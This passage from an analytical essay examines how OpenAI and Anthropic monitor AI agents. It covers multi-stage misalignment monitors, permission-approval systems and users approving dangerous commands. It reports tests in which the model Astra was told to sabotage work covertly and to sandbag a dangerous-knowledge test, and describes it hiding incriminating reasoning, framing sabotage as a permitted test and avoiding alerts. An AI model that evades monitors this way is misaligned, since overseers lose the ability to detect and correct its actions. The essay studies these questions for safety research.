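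After the incident with the credential and others like it, OpenAI built a separate monitor for longer-term misconduct. It follows the whole session and can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI tested it by recreating situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no rates and doesn't compare versions of the monitor with and without the reasoning.

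By August 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its most capable models in several stages. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every piece of text it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Since the first-stage classifiers don't read the trace as prose, a reassuring argument might affect them less than it would a small language model, but OpenAI reports no test of this in this account.

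OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes extending this kind of monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. The table compares this monitoring with the two approval systems. All three receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

| System | Agent's visible messages | Hidden reasoning | Tool results | Persuasion given as a reason for the design | Comparison with and without reasoning |
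|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auto mode classifier | No | No | No | Yes | Only with messages and tool results added together |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Yes | No | Yes | No | None reported |
| OpenAI's misalignment monitoring | Yes | Yes, where available | Yes | No | Several types of monitor, in tests of evasion by Astra |

### Concealment and persuasion

OpenAI reads reasoning traces because this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, as it reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). OpenAI says it worries that Astra will leave things out of its traces. According to the OpenAI overview, Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. Such omissions deprive the monitor of evidence, whereas a persuasive trace leads the monitor to excuse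 evidence it can see.

The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly measure whether the monitor detected the misconduct, without separating the reasons for a failure. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to secretly commit sabotage while doing ordinary coding work. Some monitors saw only the trace, some only the actions and some the full record. Monitors that saw the actions caught sabotage much more often than those that saw only the trace. A monitor that saw the full record and that OpenAI had set up to flag readily missed almost no sabotage.

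When a monitor sees only the trace, a model can escape detection by not mentioning what it did. When the monitor also sees the actions, a miss is more likely to mean that it misjudged something it saw. In one example from OpenAI, Astra presented sabotage as a permitted test, and a monitor with the full record didn't treat it as suspicious. Such cases were rare in this experiment, but OpenAI built the monitor for that environment and cared little about false alarms. Astra sometimes avoided setting off the most urgent kind of alert in the system OpenAI uses in practice. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability" for Astra than for Sol at most output lengths.

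A direct test of persuasion would keep the actions the same and vary only what the agent wrote about them. OpenAI's posts from April, July and August and its safety overview don't report such a test. The card's setup comes closer because one monitor sees only the actions, but OpenAI's discussion of the results focuses on the trace-only monitors' poor performance. Even comparing the action-only monitor with the one that sees the full record wouldn't separate the effect of the agent's admissions from that of its justifications.

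Withholding the trace would be a poor response to some kinds of misconduct. OpenAI also told its models to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. A deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake, so a monitor can learn almost nothing from the answers alone. A monitor that read Sol's reasoning caught nearly all of the deliberate mistakes, even when OpenAI told Sol to avoid detection. With Astra under the same instruction, it caught fewer than 11%. The monitor fails here because of what Astra omits from its reasoning, so hiding the rest of the trace would not help.

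OpenAI accidentally gave some of the models that grade outputs during training access to the chain of thought, which provides some evidence about whether reasoning sways them. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reports that OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the rewards these graders gave. Redwood considers this good evidence against a very large effect. But the graders were scoring outputs for training, and the finding may not apply to a monitor that has to decide whether to excuse an action. Small changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in the overall rewards, much as the gains and losses from explanations did when Bansal and colleagues averaged over correct and incorrect advice.

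### People who approve almost everything

Before auto mode, the user was the monitor. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 put the figure at 97%. An approval rate can't show that the agent persuades people, though the experiments on overreliance might suggest that it does. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a user who refuses all of them and 2% of the harmless ones will approve about 97% overall, and so will a user who approves every dangerous request and refuses 3% of the harmless ones.

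To measure how often people approve dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they refused. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

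This experiment rules out the innocent explanation, because every tester saw a dangerous request. It points to fatigue, since testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. They may have stopped reading, or a long run of harmless prompts may have led them to trust the agent. Either could happen without the agent making an argument. The testers also had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own projects.

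Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. If they refused 3%, the overall refusal rate among ordinary users, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about −1.5, meaning that they had some ability to recognise the dangerous commands but were extremely ready to approve.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. A plan contains more of the agent's prose than a permission prompt does, so if persuasion were the main reason users approve most prompts, one might expect them to accept plans more often. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because people can reject a plan for reasons of taste, and they see far fewer plans than permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode without permission prompts, so users can't be persuaded by a prompt's explanation while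 that mode is on.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a language model graded the harm, so the classifier may not account for the whole gap. The figures also don't show why people approved the harmful actions. Anthropic could have tested for persuasion by showing some testers only the dangerous command and others the same command with the agent's explanation of why it was needed.
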